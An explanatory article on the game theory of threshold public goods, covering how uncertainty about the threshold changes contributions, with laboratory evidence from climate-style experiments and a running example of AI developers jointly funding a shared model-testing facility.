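# Threshold public goods with uncertain thresholds, and the provision of shared AI safety infrastructure

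## What a threshold public good is

A public good is a good that everyone in a group can use, including those who paid nothing towards it, and that one person's use does not diminish for others. Clean air is the standard example. A threshold public good is one that the group gets only if its total contributions reach a minimum level, the threshold. Contributions beyond the threshold add nothing. *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?* (Alberti and Cartwright, 2010) gives the example of a university music centre that costs £40 million. If the university raises only £30 million, it gets no centre. Economists also call these goods "discrete" or "step-level" public goods.

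All public goods are prone to free riding, which is enjoying the good while others contribute to it. A government or foundation that wants such a good produced can reward contributors, either by paying them all the same or by paying selected or early ones more. Which is better depends on what contributors would do without a reward.

### The basic game

Suppose five AI developers would each gain $10 million from a shared facility for testing models before release, which would cost $12 million to build (these figures are invented). Together they would gain $50 million, but a developer acting alone would spend $12 million to gain $10 million, so none would build it alone. Each developer contributes either $3 million or nothing, without seeing what the others choose. The facility opens if at least four contribute, and all five can then use it, even if one didn't pay.

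Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, set out the general form of this game. Each of n players chooses whether to make a fixed contribution at cost c. If at least t players contribute, the good is provided and is worth v to every player, so contributors get v − c and everyone else gets v. If fewer than t contribute, contributors lose c and everyone else gets 0.

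What a developer should do depends only on how many of the other four pay. McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, has convenient names for the three possibilities. In the example, in millions of dollars, they look like this:

| | Lost cause (two or fewer others pay) | Pivotal (exactly three others pay) | Redundant (all four others pay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −3 | 7 | 7 |
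| Do not pay | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Gain from paying | −3 | +7 | −3 |

Paying makes sense for a developer only if it is pivotal, meaning that its contribution makes the difference between provision and failure. Suppose a developer doesn't know what the others will do, and P is its chance of being pivotal. Paying gains it v − c with probability P and loses it c otherwise, so its expected gain is Pv − c. It should therefore pay when P is greater than c/v, the cost-value ratio, which is 0.3 here. A subsidy lowers this ratio, while news of what another developer has already contributed can raise or lower P.

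A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player could gain by changing only its own choice. Nobody paying is an equilibrium, because a developer that paid alone would lose $3 million without meeting the threshold. Exactly four developers paying is also an equilibrium. Each of the four is pivotal and would lose $7 million by withdrawing, while the fifth would lose $3 million by joining because its contribution isn't needed. There are no other equilibria in which each developer makes a definite choice rather than randomizing. If all five pay, each would gain by dropping out, and if three pay, either of the other two would gain by joining.

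Palfrey and Rosenthal's general result is that it is always an equilibrium for the efficient number of players, exactly as many as the good needs, to contribute. The theory does not determine which players they will be. If four of five developers must pay, there are five possible groups of payers, and each developer prefers the one that leaves it out, because the free rider ends up with $10 million and the others with $7 million each. For groups of four, *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games* (Spiller and Bolle, 2017) counts the equilibria in which no player randomizes. There are four when the good needs one contributor, seven when it needs two, five when it needs three and two when it needs all four. Each count except the first includes the equilibrium in which nobody pays. When one contributor is enough, universal abstention is not an equilibrium, because a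 single player can produce the good and would want to.

Developers that cannot talk to each other may, in effect, choose at random, each paying with some probability p. For this to be an equilibrium, each developer must be indifferent between paying and not paying, so the chance that its payment decides whether the facility opens must equal the ratio of cost to value. In the example this means 4p³(1 − p) = 0.3, so p is about 0.55 or about 0.90. The facility opens about 26 percent of the time at the lower value of p and about 91 percent at the higher.

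Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, study a large population that forms groups at random, where the behaviour that earns more spreads. They find that if the threshold is more than one contributor but less than the whole group, and the cost is low enough, the smaller of the two solutions is a tipping point and the larger is stable. With the developers' figures, a population that starts with less than 55 percent contributors falls to zero, and one that starts with more settles near 90 percent. If a contribution cost more than about $4.2 million, contributing would die out unless everyone contributed at the start, even though four contributors out of five would still be an equilibrium for a group that had already settled which four would contribute.

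The ordinary public goods game has no threshold, and each contribution adds the same amount to a common benefit, whatever the others do. Suppose every $3 million buys extra testing worth $2 million to each of the five developers. If all five pay, each gets $10 million in benefits for its $3 million, which leaves it exactly as well off as a payer in the threshold game. But each developer's own $3 million brings it only $2 million in benefits, however many others pay. Contributing nothing is therefore the dominant choice, meaning the best one regardless of what anyone else does, and in the only equilibrium nobody contributes.

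Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010) write in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* that imposing a threshold, in the form of a minimum project size, turns a game with an inefficient equilibrium into a coordination game with better equilibria. In an ordinary public goods game, a subsidy has to keep covering the gap between cost and private return for every contributor. In a threshold game, it may only have to move the group from one equilibrium to another. An equal payment that drew in all five developers would also buy one contribution the facility doesn't need, which is the first reason to think it might matter who is paid.

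### Divisible contributions and refunds

Yes-or-no contributions suit decisions such as whether to join a consortium. Money is divisible, and there are many more equilibria when players can give any amount. In the version that Alberti and Cartwright describe, any list of contributions that adds up exactly to the threshold is an equilibrium, as long as each player gives less than the good is worth to them. For the $12 million testing facility, five developers could give $2.4 million each, or one could give $9 million, another $3 million and the rest nothing. The equal split is an obvious target if the developers are alike, but much less so if one is ten times the size of another. Nobody giving anything is still an equilibrium, since a lone donor would have to cover the full amount.

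The rules must also specify whether contributors lose their money or get it back if the total falls short. With a refund, a pledge costs nothing unless the facility opens, so the −3 in the left-hand column of the table becomes 0. This removes the fear of wasting money, but not the temptation to let others pay.

Palfrey and Rosenthal show that, in theory, a refund preserves every equilibrium in definite choices and may add more. Oddly, all the equilibria it adds in the example are failures. If one or two developers have pledged, they lose nothing by keeping their pledges, and no single outsider can reach the threshold by joining them. The refund therefore raises the number of failing equilibria from one to sixteen.

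They are fragile, however. Suppose each developer thinks there is a tiny probability that the others will pledge by mistake. Its own pledge is pivotal if three others do so and redundant if four or more do, but three mistakes are far more likely than four. With fewer than three, its pledge costs nothing, so it should pledge. Peña and colleagues find a corresponding result for populations. When contributors pay only if the good is provided, populations no longer settle at zero contribution, and any mixed population moves to a single stable share of contributors, unless the good needs the whole group. With the developers' figures, that share is again about 90 percent, but there is no longer a tipping point below it.

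Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, made the strongest case for this arrangement. In their model, players may give any amount. The group buys the good if the contributions cover its cost, and otherwise everyone gets a refund. Bagnoli and Lipman keep only the equilibria that survive small mistakes and in which nobody uses a strategy that another strategy would match or beat in every circumstance. The remaining outcomes are exactly the core, the set of outcomes that no subgroup could improve on by acting on its own. In all of them, the group buys the good whenever it is worth its cost. The mechanism is about as simple as a pledge drive, and the result surprised economists who expected free riding to prevent private provision. The proof assumes that every player knows what the good is worth to all the others, which competing AI developers would not know.

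### What people do when they know the threshold

Experimental groups succeed much less often than Bagnoli and Lipman's theorem suggests. Alberti and Cartwright, citing Croson and Marks's 2000 meta-analysis, put the usual success rate at around 40 to 60 percent. Croson and Marks explained part of the variation by the step return, which is the value of the good to one player divided by an equal share of the threshold. For the testing facility, it would be 10 divided by 2.4, or a little over 4. Groups succeed more often when the step return is higher, although in theory provision is an equilibrium at any step return above 1.

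The size of people's budgets also seems to matter. Alberti and Cartwright had 120 students play in fixed groups of five for 25 rounds, with refunds, and varied the players' budgets. Groups succeeded most often when budgets were either small or large. With small budgets, nearly everyone had to give nearly everything, so nobody could hope to free ride. With large budgets, a few people could fund the good themselves. Groups did worse with intermediate budgets, when funding the good required a real sacrifice but no one person was critical to it. Each condition had only four or five groups, so this pattern is only suggestive.

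Spiller and Bolle found the same sensitivity to being needed in yes-or-no games. They put players in groups of four, reshuffled after every round, and set the threshold at one, two, three or four contributors. When a contribution cost 40 percent of what the good was worth, about 36 percent of players contributed if one contributor was enough, and between 74 and 81 percent did if all four were needed. This is close to the opposite of what we would expect from cautious players. With a threshold of four, a single defector wastes everyone else's money, and a standard theory of choice under that kind of risk predicts zero contribution. Players also contributed more often after a round in which they had been pivotal, even though they now had new partners and could learn little from the previous round.

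A high contribution rate does not guarantee that the good is provided. If the players in those groups chose independently, the good that needed one contributor would have been provided roughly 83 percent of the time, and the good that needed four only about 36 percent. Groups can also contribute too much, since contributions past the threshold are wasted. In *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (Chessa, Chessa and colleagues, 2026), 94 pairs of people sorted recycling towards a joint target. Pairs who had first met briefly as avatars did better because they overshot the target less, without contributing more.

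Imposing a threshold is not always a good idea. In the one-shot experiment of Rauchdobler and colleagues, players often failed to coordinate, and imposed thresholds were at best ineffective and often made things worse, across a range of threshold levels and refund rates. Players who meet only once cannot learn what the others will do, so the experiment may be a fair model of some real fundraising efforts but a poor one of firms that deal with each other for years.

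### AI safety as a public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) examines how well the idea of a global public good fits AI safety. The argument in favour is the free-rider argument applied worldwide. A company that invests in making AI safer bears the whole cost, but everyone benefits, including its competitors. States are in the same position towards each other. Each may hold back because it expects others to invest, and total investment is then too low.

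They acknowledge limits to this. Calling safety everyone's responsibility can dilute the accountability of the few firms and governments that build advanced systems. Safety research is often hard to separate from research that makes systems more capable, so a state may not want to share it with a rival. Testing protocols and incident response procedures are easier to separate than alignment research, the technical work of making a system pursue the aims its developers intend. Poorer countries may be bound by requirements that slow their development and that they had little part in writing. Many of the inputs, such as computing power, money and specialist staff, are not public goods, because they are scarce and those who have them can withhold them.

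That last point applies to the imaginary testing facility, because its owners could admit only those who paid. It would then be what economists call a club good, and most of the free-rider problem would go away. If the facility has room for only so many tests, one developer's use leaves less room for others. The lower risk of an accident that would harm everyone is still a public good, and so is the knowledge the facility produces, if the owners publish it.

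Not every public good has a threshold. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three kinds of public good. Some depend on the sum of everybody's efforts, and they suggest shared standards for safety assessment as an example. Others depend on the weakest link, such as basic monitoring in every country where people develop or deploy AI. The third kind depends on the single best effort, such as a breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) that everyone can then adopt. A threshold good is a special case of the first kind, in which all the benefit arrives when the total reaches the threshold. If each player's contribution is yes-or-no, a good with a threshold of all n players is also a weakest-link good, and one with a threshold of one player is also a best-effort good.

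Real goods seldom have such a sharp threshold. A half-funded testing centre, for example, could probably run some tests. But the analysis does not need a perfect step. Peña and colleagues show that a benefit that rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again can produce the same pattern: a stable state in which nobody contributes, a tipping point, and a stable share of contributors. This requires that the cost of contributing be neither too high nor too low. The assumption that contributors know where the steep part lies is harder to defend. Without that knowledge, none of them can be sure that their own contribution would be pivotal if exactly three others paid.

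## How an uncertain threshold changes the incentive to contribute

Suppose the five developers still value the testing facility at $10 million each, and each can still pay $3 million or nothing, but nobody knows whether the facility will need three, four or five payments. Each possibility is equally likely. If four developers pay, there is a one-in-three chance that the facility also needs the fifth developer's payment. That chance of securing a $10 million benefit is worth about $3.3 million, so the fifth developer should pay the $3 million. The same reasoning applies to each of the others, so it is an equilibrium for all five to pay. It would not be an equilibrium if the threshold were known to be four, because one developer could free ride.

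If the facility might also need only two payments, and all four possibilities are equally likely, the fifth payment is worth only $2.5 million and the developer should keep its money. The same is true of each of the other payments, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to pay, even though the added possibility lowers the facility's average cost.

The developers in this example face threshold uncertainty, meaning they know the probability of each possible threshold but not which one holds. Many economists would call this risk. It differs from ambiguity, where contributors don't know the probabilities either.

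### The condition for contributing

Without refunds, the rule is the same as with a known threshold: a player should contribute if its chance of being pivotal is at least the cost-value ratio, c/v. The difference is that this chance now depends both on how many others contribute and on where the threshold lies. McBride writes f(x) for the probability that the threshold is x. A player is pivotal if the threshold is x and exactly x − 1 others contribute, so its chance of being pivotal is

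P = the sum, over all possible thresholds x, of Pr(exactly x − 1 others contribute) × f(x).

In an equilibrium where every player makes a definite choice, each correctly anticipates what the others do, and the only remaining doubt is about the threshold. Suppose C players contribute. Each of them sees C − 1 others contributing and is pivotal only if the threshold is exactly C. A player who stays out sees C contributors and would be pivotal only if the threshold were C + 1. Nobody wants to change their choice when

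f(C) ≥ c/v ≥ f(C + 1).

Only half of the condition applies when nobody or everybody contributes. Nobody contributing is an equilibrium if f(1) ≤ c/v, and everybody contributing is an equilibrium if f(n) ≥ c/v, where n is the number of players. Palfrey and Rosenthal's game is the special case in which f equals 1 at the known threshold and 0 elsewhere.

The quantity f(C) is also the amount the Cth contribution adds to the probability of provision. If the distribution of thresholds has a single peak, this amount rises with C up to the most likely threshold and falls after it. McBride shows that any equilibrium with contributions must have at least as many contributors as the most likely threshold. With fewer, if the last contribution was worth making, the next is worth even more, so another person would contribute. McBride also shows that at most one positive number of contributors can be an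 equilibrium, provided neighbouring thresholds are not equally likely. If even the most likely threshold has a probability below c/v, nobody contributes.

### Wider uncertainty can raise or lower contributions

Take ten players who each face a cost of 1, and two distributions with the same average threshold of 5.

| Threshold | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow distribution | 0% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
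| Wide distribution | 15% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 15% |

If the good is worth 8 to each player, the cost-value ratio is 12.5 percent. Under the narrow distribution, the sixth contributor has a 20 percent chance of being pivotal and a seventh would have none, so six players contribute. Under the wide distribution, the seventh contributor has a 15 percent chance, which is above the cost-value ratio, so seven contribute.

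If the good is worth only 3, the ratio is 33.3 percent. Under the narrow distribution, the fifth contributor's 60 percent chance exceeds that but the sixth's 20 percent does not, so five players contribute. Under the wide distribution, no contributor's chance exceeds 30 percent, so no one contributes.

Widening the threshold distribution moves probability from the middle to both ends. This strengthens the incentive to contribute when the good is worth a lot relative to the cost, because players keep joining until their number is far into the right tail, where widening adds probability. It weakens the incentive when the good is worth little, because only the peak is high enough to justify contributing, and widening lowers the peak. The next table applies the same condition to other values of the good.

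| Value of the good to each player | Narrow: contributors | Narrow: chance of provision | Wide: contributors | Wide: chance of provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 6.67 | 6 | 100% | 7 | 100% |
| 5 to 6.67 | 6 | 100% | 6 | 85% |
| 3.33 to 5 | 5 | 80% | 5 | 65% |
| 1.67 to 3.33 | 5 | 80% | 0 | 0% |
| Below 1.67 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

These figures assume that the players reach the equilibrium with contributions whenever one exists. There is always also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes, because no single player can reach a threshold of three or more.

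The number of contributors doesn't reliably show how well a group is doing. In the middle rows, wider uncertainty leaves the number unchanged but makes the good less likely to be provided. In the top row, it adds a seventh contributor, who only restores the certainty that six could achieve before. But wider uncertainty can also leave the group better off. Suppose the good is worth 8 and the distribution starts even narrower, with 10, 80 and 10 percent on thresholds of 4, 5 and 6. A sixth contribution has only a 10 percent chance of making the difference, which is too small to justify it, so five players contribute and provision fails one time in ten. Widening the distribution to 20, 60 and 20 percent leads a sixth player to contribute, which makes provision certain.

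McBride proves the general version for two single-peaked distributions with the same average, where one is a spread-out version of the other. If the cost-value ratio is low enough, contributions under the wider distribution are at least as high as under the narrower one. If the ratio is high enough and the narrower distribution has the higher peak, they are at most as high. The low-ratio result requires a group large enough to meet every possible threshold. If the example had six players instead of ten, all six would contribute at a value of 8 under either distribution, but under the wide one there would be a 15 percent chance that the threshold was too high for them to meet.

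Contributions can also rise and then fall to zero as uncertainty grows. *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (McBride, 2010) gives an example with five players and a cost-value ratio of 0.3. Three players contribute if the threshold is certainly three, four contribute if it is equally likely to be two, three or four, and none contribute if it is equally likely to be any number from one to five. With a ratio of 0.15, the number of contributors in these three cases is three, four and five.

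The analysis so far assumes that the players have settled who contributes. If they choose at random instead, each player is uncertain about the others' choices as well as the threshold. When the good is worth 3, a player in the ten-player example needs a 33 percent chance of being pivotal to justify contributing. If all the others contribute with the same probability, that chance never exceeds about 24 percent under the narrow distribution, or 26 percent with a known threshold of five, so no one contributes in either case. When the good is worth 8, the stable contribution rates are about 65 percent under the narrow distribution and 66 percent under the wide one, so wider uncertainty still raises contributions, but only slightly.

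### Why the best equilibrium may still be inadequate

With a known threshold, there is always an equilibrium in which the efficient number of players contributes, and the difficulty is reaching it. An uncertain threshold can remove that equilibrium. In the ten-player example with a value of 3 and the narrow distribution, five players contribute and the good fails 20 percent of the time. A sixth contribution would cost 1 and raise the probability of provision by 20 percentage points, which is worth 6 to the group but only 0.6 to the player who makes it. The sixth contribution would raise the players' total expected payoff from 19 to 24, but better coordination among self-interested players would not bring it about.

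The wide distribution makes the gap much larger. Seven contributors would secure the good and give the group a total payoff of 23, but in the only equilibrium the total payoff is zero. Wider uncertainty lowers the total payoff by 1 if the group cooperates fully and by 19 if its members are self-interested.

Nitzan and Romano (1990) were the first to analyse this problem, in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*. They call an equilibrium undominated if no other equilibrium makes some players better off without making others worse off. The undominated equilibria provide the good efficiently when the players know its cost. When the cost is uncertain, there is often only one undominated equilibrium, and every equilibrium provides too little. They show that this happens under some distributions even with arbitrarily little uncertainty, and under all distributions if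 there is enough uncertainty.

Suppose n players can give any amount, each values the good at v, and there are no refunds. When contributions total T, one more dollar raises the probability of provision by h(T), the density of the threshold distribution at that point. That dollar's expected value is v × h(T) to the player who gives it and n times as much to the group. If the density tapers smoothly to zero at the top of the range, there is a stretch near the top where another dollar is worth less than a dollar to any one player but more than a dollar to the group. Players stop short of that stretch however narrow the range is. If the density is instead flat and ends abruptly, players may cover the whole range when it is narrow, because the density stays high all the way to the top. When the range is wide enough, the density is too low everywhere and nobody gives anything.

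Letting people contribute small amounts doesn't solve the problem. A very small contribution costs almost nothing, but it is also almost never pivotal, and its cost and its chance of being pivotal shrink in proportion. McBride argues in a 2004 draft that allowing small contributions does solve the problem, provided the players can afford the highest possible threshold, because such contributions cost so little.

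*Provision of step-level public goods under uncertainty* (Suleiman, 1997) compares three models of how a player might decide: one based on the player's subjective expectations, one cooperative and one strategic. It evaluates them for a uniform distribution, in which every threshold in the range is equally likely. The choice of model matters a great deal in that case. With w possible thresholds, each contribution within the range adds 1/w to the probability of provision. A self-interested player contributes only if v/w is at least c, while one who counts the benefit to all n players contributes if nv/w is at least c. For the five developers, the first condition holds for up to three possible thresholds and the second for up to sixteen.

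Under a uniform distribution, every contribution within the range has the same chance of being pivotal, so players don't need to guess exactly how many others will contribute. This makes harder versions of the game tractable. *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2009) finds a unique equilibrium in a version with refunds where players don't know each other's values. Theorists still vary the distribution's shape and width. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) compares uniform and bell-shaped distributions with ones weighted towards low or high thresholds, in a model where players can pay to learn the threshold before they act.

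### The dividing line

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) applies the same reasoning to climate change. Each of N countries decides how much to cut its emissions. If the total cut, Q, falls short of an unknown threshold, every country suffers a loss X. Each unit cut also gives every country a small benefit b by slowing gradual warming. A country that cuts q units pays cq²/2, so its next unit costs cq.

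A self-interested country keeps cutting until the cost of the next unit matches what that unit brings it. One unit brings the direct benefit b and lowers the chance of catastrophe by f(Q), which is now a density. The country therefore stops where

b − cq + X × f(Q) = 0, or f(Q) = (cq − b)/X.

The left-hand side of the second equation is the chance that the next unit is pivotal. The right-hand side is the unit's net cost to the country divided by what the country stands to lose. The equation is McBride's condition, with (cq − b)/X as the cost-value ratio.

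Barrett considers an example with 20 countries in which b and c both equal 1. If the threshold is known to be 600, avoiding catastrophe is worthwhile for the group when X is at least 50, and no country will abandon its share when X is at least about 421. If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 550 and 650, eliminating the risk is worthwhile for the group when X is at least 78, so the group's calculation barely changes. But each country's last unit has a net cost of 31.5 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, so a country will keep to its share only if X is at least 3,150. Barrett's table gives 9,923, which corresponds to adding up the net cost to one country as all 20 increase their cuts together, but a single country chooses only its own cuts. The correction doesn't change his qualitative conclusion that uncertainty about the threshold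 can make countries want to cut more and yet cause them to cut less.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, simplify the costs and obtain a sharp boundary. Each player can contribute a limited number of cheap units at cA each, and then expensive units at cB each. Every unit returns b to each player, whoever contributed it. These returns alone would justify cheap units for the group but not for an individual, and expensive units for neither. The threshold is uniformly distributed between Qmin and Qmax, and the cheap units together cannot take the group past Qmin, so avoiding the loss depends on the expensive units.

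Suppose total contributions are already within the range and a player considers one more dear unit. It costs cB and returns b, so its net cost is cB − b. It lowers the chance of losing X by 1/(Qmax − Qmin). The unit is worth contributing if

X/(Qmax − Qmin) ≥ cB − b,

which rearranges to

Qmax − Qmin ≤ X/(cB − b).

The right-hand side is the cutoff. Because the cost per unit is constant and the distribution is flat, either all the expensive units within the range pass the test or none do. If they pass, it is an equilibrium for each player to contribute an equal share of Qmax, which removes the risk. If they fail, nobody contributes an expensive unit, the cheap units alone don't reduce the chance of missing the threshold, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing. When the range is very narrow, the equal-share equilibrium also requires that each player prefer paying its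 whole share to contributing nothing and suffering the loss.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory version, each of ten players stood to lose €15. The more expensive units of contribution cost €1 each, and every unit returned €0.05 to each player. Full contribution is an equilibrium only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 units. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, the last expensive unit reduces its contributor's expected loss by €1.50 at a net cost of €0.95, so full contribution is an equilibrium. A player who dropped out entirely would save about €6 but lose €15. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, the last unit reduces the expected loss by only €0.75, so a player gains €0.20 by withholding it. Every player has the same incentive, so contributions unravel, even though full contribution would leave each of them €16 better off than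 no contribution.

McBride's condition gives the same dividing line for yes-or-no contributions. With w equally likely thresholds, f(C) is 1/w, so the requirement that 1/w be at least c/v becomes w ≤ v/c. For the developers, v/c is 10/3, so three possible thresholds sustained their payments and four did not. The same reversal occurs here as in the ten-player example. As the range widens around an average of 150, total contributions rise from 150 to 155 and beyond, because players must cover the highest possible threshold, and then drop to zero at the dividing line.

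A uniform subsidy of s for each expensive unit lowers its net cost and moves the line to X/(cB − b − s). A subsidy of €0.20 per unit would be just enough for the range from 140 to 160, but a range from 100 to 200 would require €0.80, most of the unit's cost. Even then, the subsidy only makes full contribution possible, and contributing nothing remains an equilibrium because no player can reach the range alone.

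The line is sharp because the distribution is flat and the cost per unit is constant. Under a bell-shaped distribution, the last units before certainty have almost no chance of being pivotal, so players stop contributing before they have removed the risk. Barrett regards the uniform distribution as unusually favourable to coordination because its abrupt upper end gives players a definite point to aim at. Someone funding a real project should therefore not expect support to disappear at a precise width of uncertainty.

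### Uncertainty about the size of the loss

Uncertainty about how bad failure would be has no comparable effect in these models. If the ten players know that the threshold is 150 but not whether failure would cost them nothing or €30 each, with equal probability, the expected loss from failure is still €15. When the group is on course to reach exactly 150, a player who withholds one expensive unit saves €0.95 but ensures that the group fails, so the incentive to contribute is as strong as when the loss is known to be €15. If the loss is instead fixed at €15 and the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 200, withholding one unit raises the chance of failure by only one percentage point, which costs the player an expected €0.15.

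If the loss is uncertain, its average, E(X), replaces X in the pivotality condition. The benefit of another unit becomes E(X) × f(Q), but the chance of being pivotal doesn't change. Barrett's example of an uncertain loss with a known threshold is the Millennium Bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. Uncertainty about the threshold lowers the chance of being pivotal near the middle of the range, even if the players know how large the loss would be.

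The result requires players to be risk neutral, meaning they care only about average payoffs, and the loss to have a finite average, which some very heavy-tailed distributions lack. It also requires the size of the loss to be unrelated to the threshold. If failure would be worst when the threshold is high, players would have more reason to contribute the last few units than they would if the loss were always equal to its overall average.

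Risk aversion can raise or lower the incentive to contribute. When the threshold is known and everyone else is contributing, a risk-averse player has an extra reason to contribute, because doing so removes the danger. When the threshold is uncertain, the player may contribute and still suffer the loss. McBride notes that risk aversion makes players worry more about contributing to a lost cause and less about contributing unnecessarily.

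## Laboratory experiments with uncertain thresholds

Researchers have widened the range of possible thresholds while keeping the average fixed, and have found everything from a complete collapse in contributions to a small increase. Differences in how likely a contribution was to be pivotal explain most of this variation, but people also gave a good deal when a self-interested player would have given nothing.

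### A known threshold against a wide range

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. The public good was avoiding a loss. The payoffs matched those in the earlier ten-player example of the dividing line, and players contributed poker chips. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. The instructions never mentioned climate change.

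After five practice rounds with changing partners, the students played once for money. Before contributing, each player proposed a group total and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone could see these figures, which were not binding. Ten groups played under each of four conditions.

| Condition | Threshold | Loss per player | Mean group contribution | Lowest and highest group | Groups that avoided the loss |
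|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | 150 | €15 | 151 | 136, 159 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss uncertain | 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 152, 161 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 55, 107 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 44, 120 | 0 of 10 |

Of the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, 16 gave too little to have any chance of meeting it. The other four had chances between 7 and 20 percent, and all of them missed the threshold when it was drawn. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, as the theory predicts for risk-neutral players. Judging by a questionnaire, about six in ten of these students were risk averse, but they did not contribute noticeably more or less than the others.

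Eighteen of the 20 groups with a known threshold succeeded, far above the 40 to 60 percent usual in threshold experiments. The conditions were favourable, since fifteen chips each was an obvious equal split and it cost a player €6 to help avoid a loss of €15. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute much of this success to communication, which few earlier experimenters had allowed. In both groups that failed, a single player gave much less than they had pledged.

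### Either side of the dividing line

Comparing a known threshold of 150 chips with a range of 100 to 200 doesn't show how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. In theory, the limit with these payoffs is a range 15.8 chips wide. To test this, Barrett and Dannenberg ran the experiment in 2014 with three narrower ranges, using 100 new students for each, and added the results to their earlier ones.

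| Possible thresholds | Width | Mean proposal for the group | Mean total pledged | Mean total given | Lowest and highest group | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 136, 159 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 158 | 151 | 154 | 148, 160 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 161 | 151 | 117 | 80, 139 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 163 | 154 | 113 | 68, 130 | 46% |
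| 100 to 200 | 100 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 55, 107 | 18% |

When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, four of the ten groups gave enough to rule out the loss, and the other six had between a 30 and an 80 percent chance of avoiding it. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group had any chance of avoiding the loss, because the highest total was 139 chips, one short of the bottom of the range.

The private gain from defecting in that condition was small. If the other nine players each gave 16 chips, a player who gave only the ten cheap ones could expect to finish with €13.20 instead of €12, before the participation fee. But if four players did this, the total would fall to 136, and every expensive chip the others bought would be wasted.

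Easier coordination can't explain why groups did better with the narrower range, because ten players can reach 160 by giving 16 chips each but can't split 155 equally in whole chips. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that this makes the results for 145 to 155 more impressive, since some players had to give more than others.

Behaviour changed somewhere between widths of 10 and 20, which is consistent with a line at 15.8 but doesn't establish its exact position. Contributions fell less abruptly than the theory predicts. They should have been zero for all three of the wider ranges but were 117, 113 and 77, and the drop to 77 was statistically significant. The chance of provision, however, fell to zero or nearly zero as soon as the width passed the line.

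A collapse like this may also happen because players misjudge the threshold. In experiments where people draw on a shared resource of unknown size, they tend to overestimate its size as uncertainty grows, and so take too much. Barrett and Dannenberg asked their players to guess the threshold before it was drawn. The average guess was between 149 and 151 in all four uncertain conditions, so the players facing wide ranges were not expecting a low threshold.

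### What the pledges were worth

A funder who relied on pledges from the groups with the widest threshold range would have expected 158 chips and received 77. The most common pledge in these groups was the maximum of 20 chips, but only two of the 100 players gave that many.

With a known threshold, pledges let players correct a shortfall, and players generally gave more than they had promised if the pledges totaled less than 150. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, some players responded to a low total by raising their contributions, while others cut theirs. Once uncertainty passed the dividing line, contributions bore no clear relation to the group's total pledges.

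The players' explanations of their pledges fit this. When the threshold was 150, 71 percent said they had pledged mainly to signal what they would give or to build trust, and 17 percent to encourage others to contribute. When it lay between 100 and 200, the figures were 24 and 66 percent. Players were now using pledges mostly to persuade others, and many recognized this. The share who trusted the others "very much" to keep their pledges was 47 percent for both narrow ranges, 27 percent for 140 to 160 and 10 percent for 100 to 200.

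Players felt most betrayed just beyond the dividing line. After the game, 30 percent of those who had faced a range of 140 to 160 felt strongly that others had betrayed their trust, compared with 16 percent of those who had faced the widest range. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that the players with the widest range had not expected anything better.

A non-binding promise is therefore good evidence of what someone will do only when keeping it is in their interest. Students in these experiments kept their promises less often as the range of possible thresholds widened, although in all five conditions they said they usually keep their word.

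### Thresholds with unknown probabilities

Funders of a real project may not know how likely each possible threshold is. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) compared this situation, called ambiguity, with a known threshold and with an uncertain threshold with known probabilities. In the experiment, 180 students played in groups of six. Each student started with €40, could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds, and saw everyone's contributions after each round. If the group's total missed the threshold, every player lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

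In one condition the threshold was €120. In another it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from zero to €240. To create ambiguity, the experimenters sent a student who didn't know the purpose to another room to distribute 52 balls among the same 13 values however they liked. The players knew about this procedure, but neither they nor the experimenters knew how the balls were distributed. At the end, a volunteer drew one of the balls to set the threshold.

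| Condition | Mean group contribution | Lowest and highest group | Groups that gave at least €100 | Groups that gave at least €120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold | €121 | €120, €126 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Known probabilities | €101 | €58, €122 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Unknown probabilities | €83 | €26, €118 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Every group that knew the threshold met it. For the other two conditions, the last two columns show how many groups would have met a threshold of €100 or €120.

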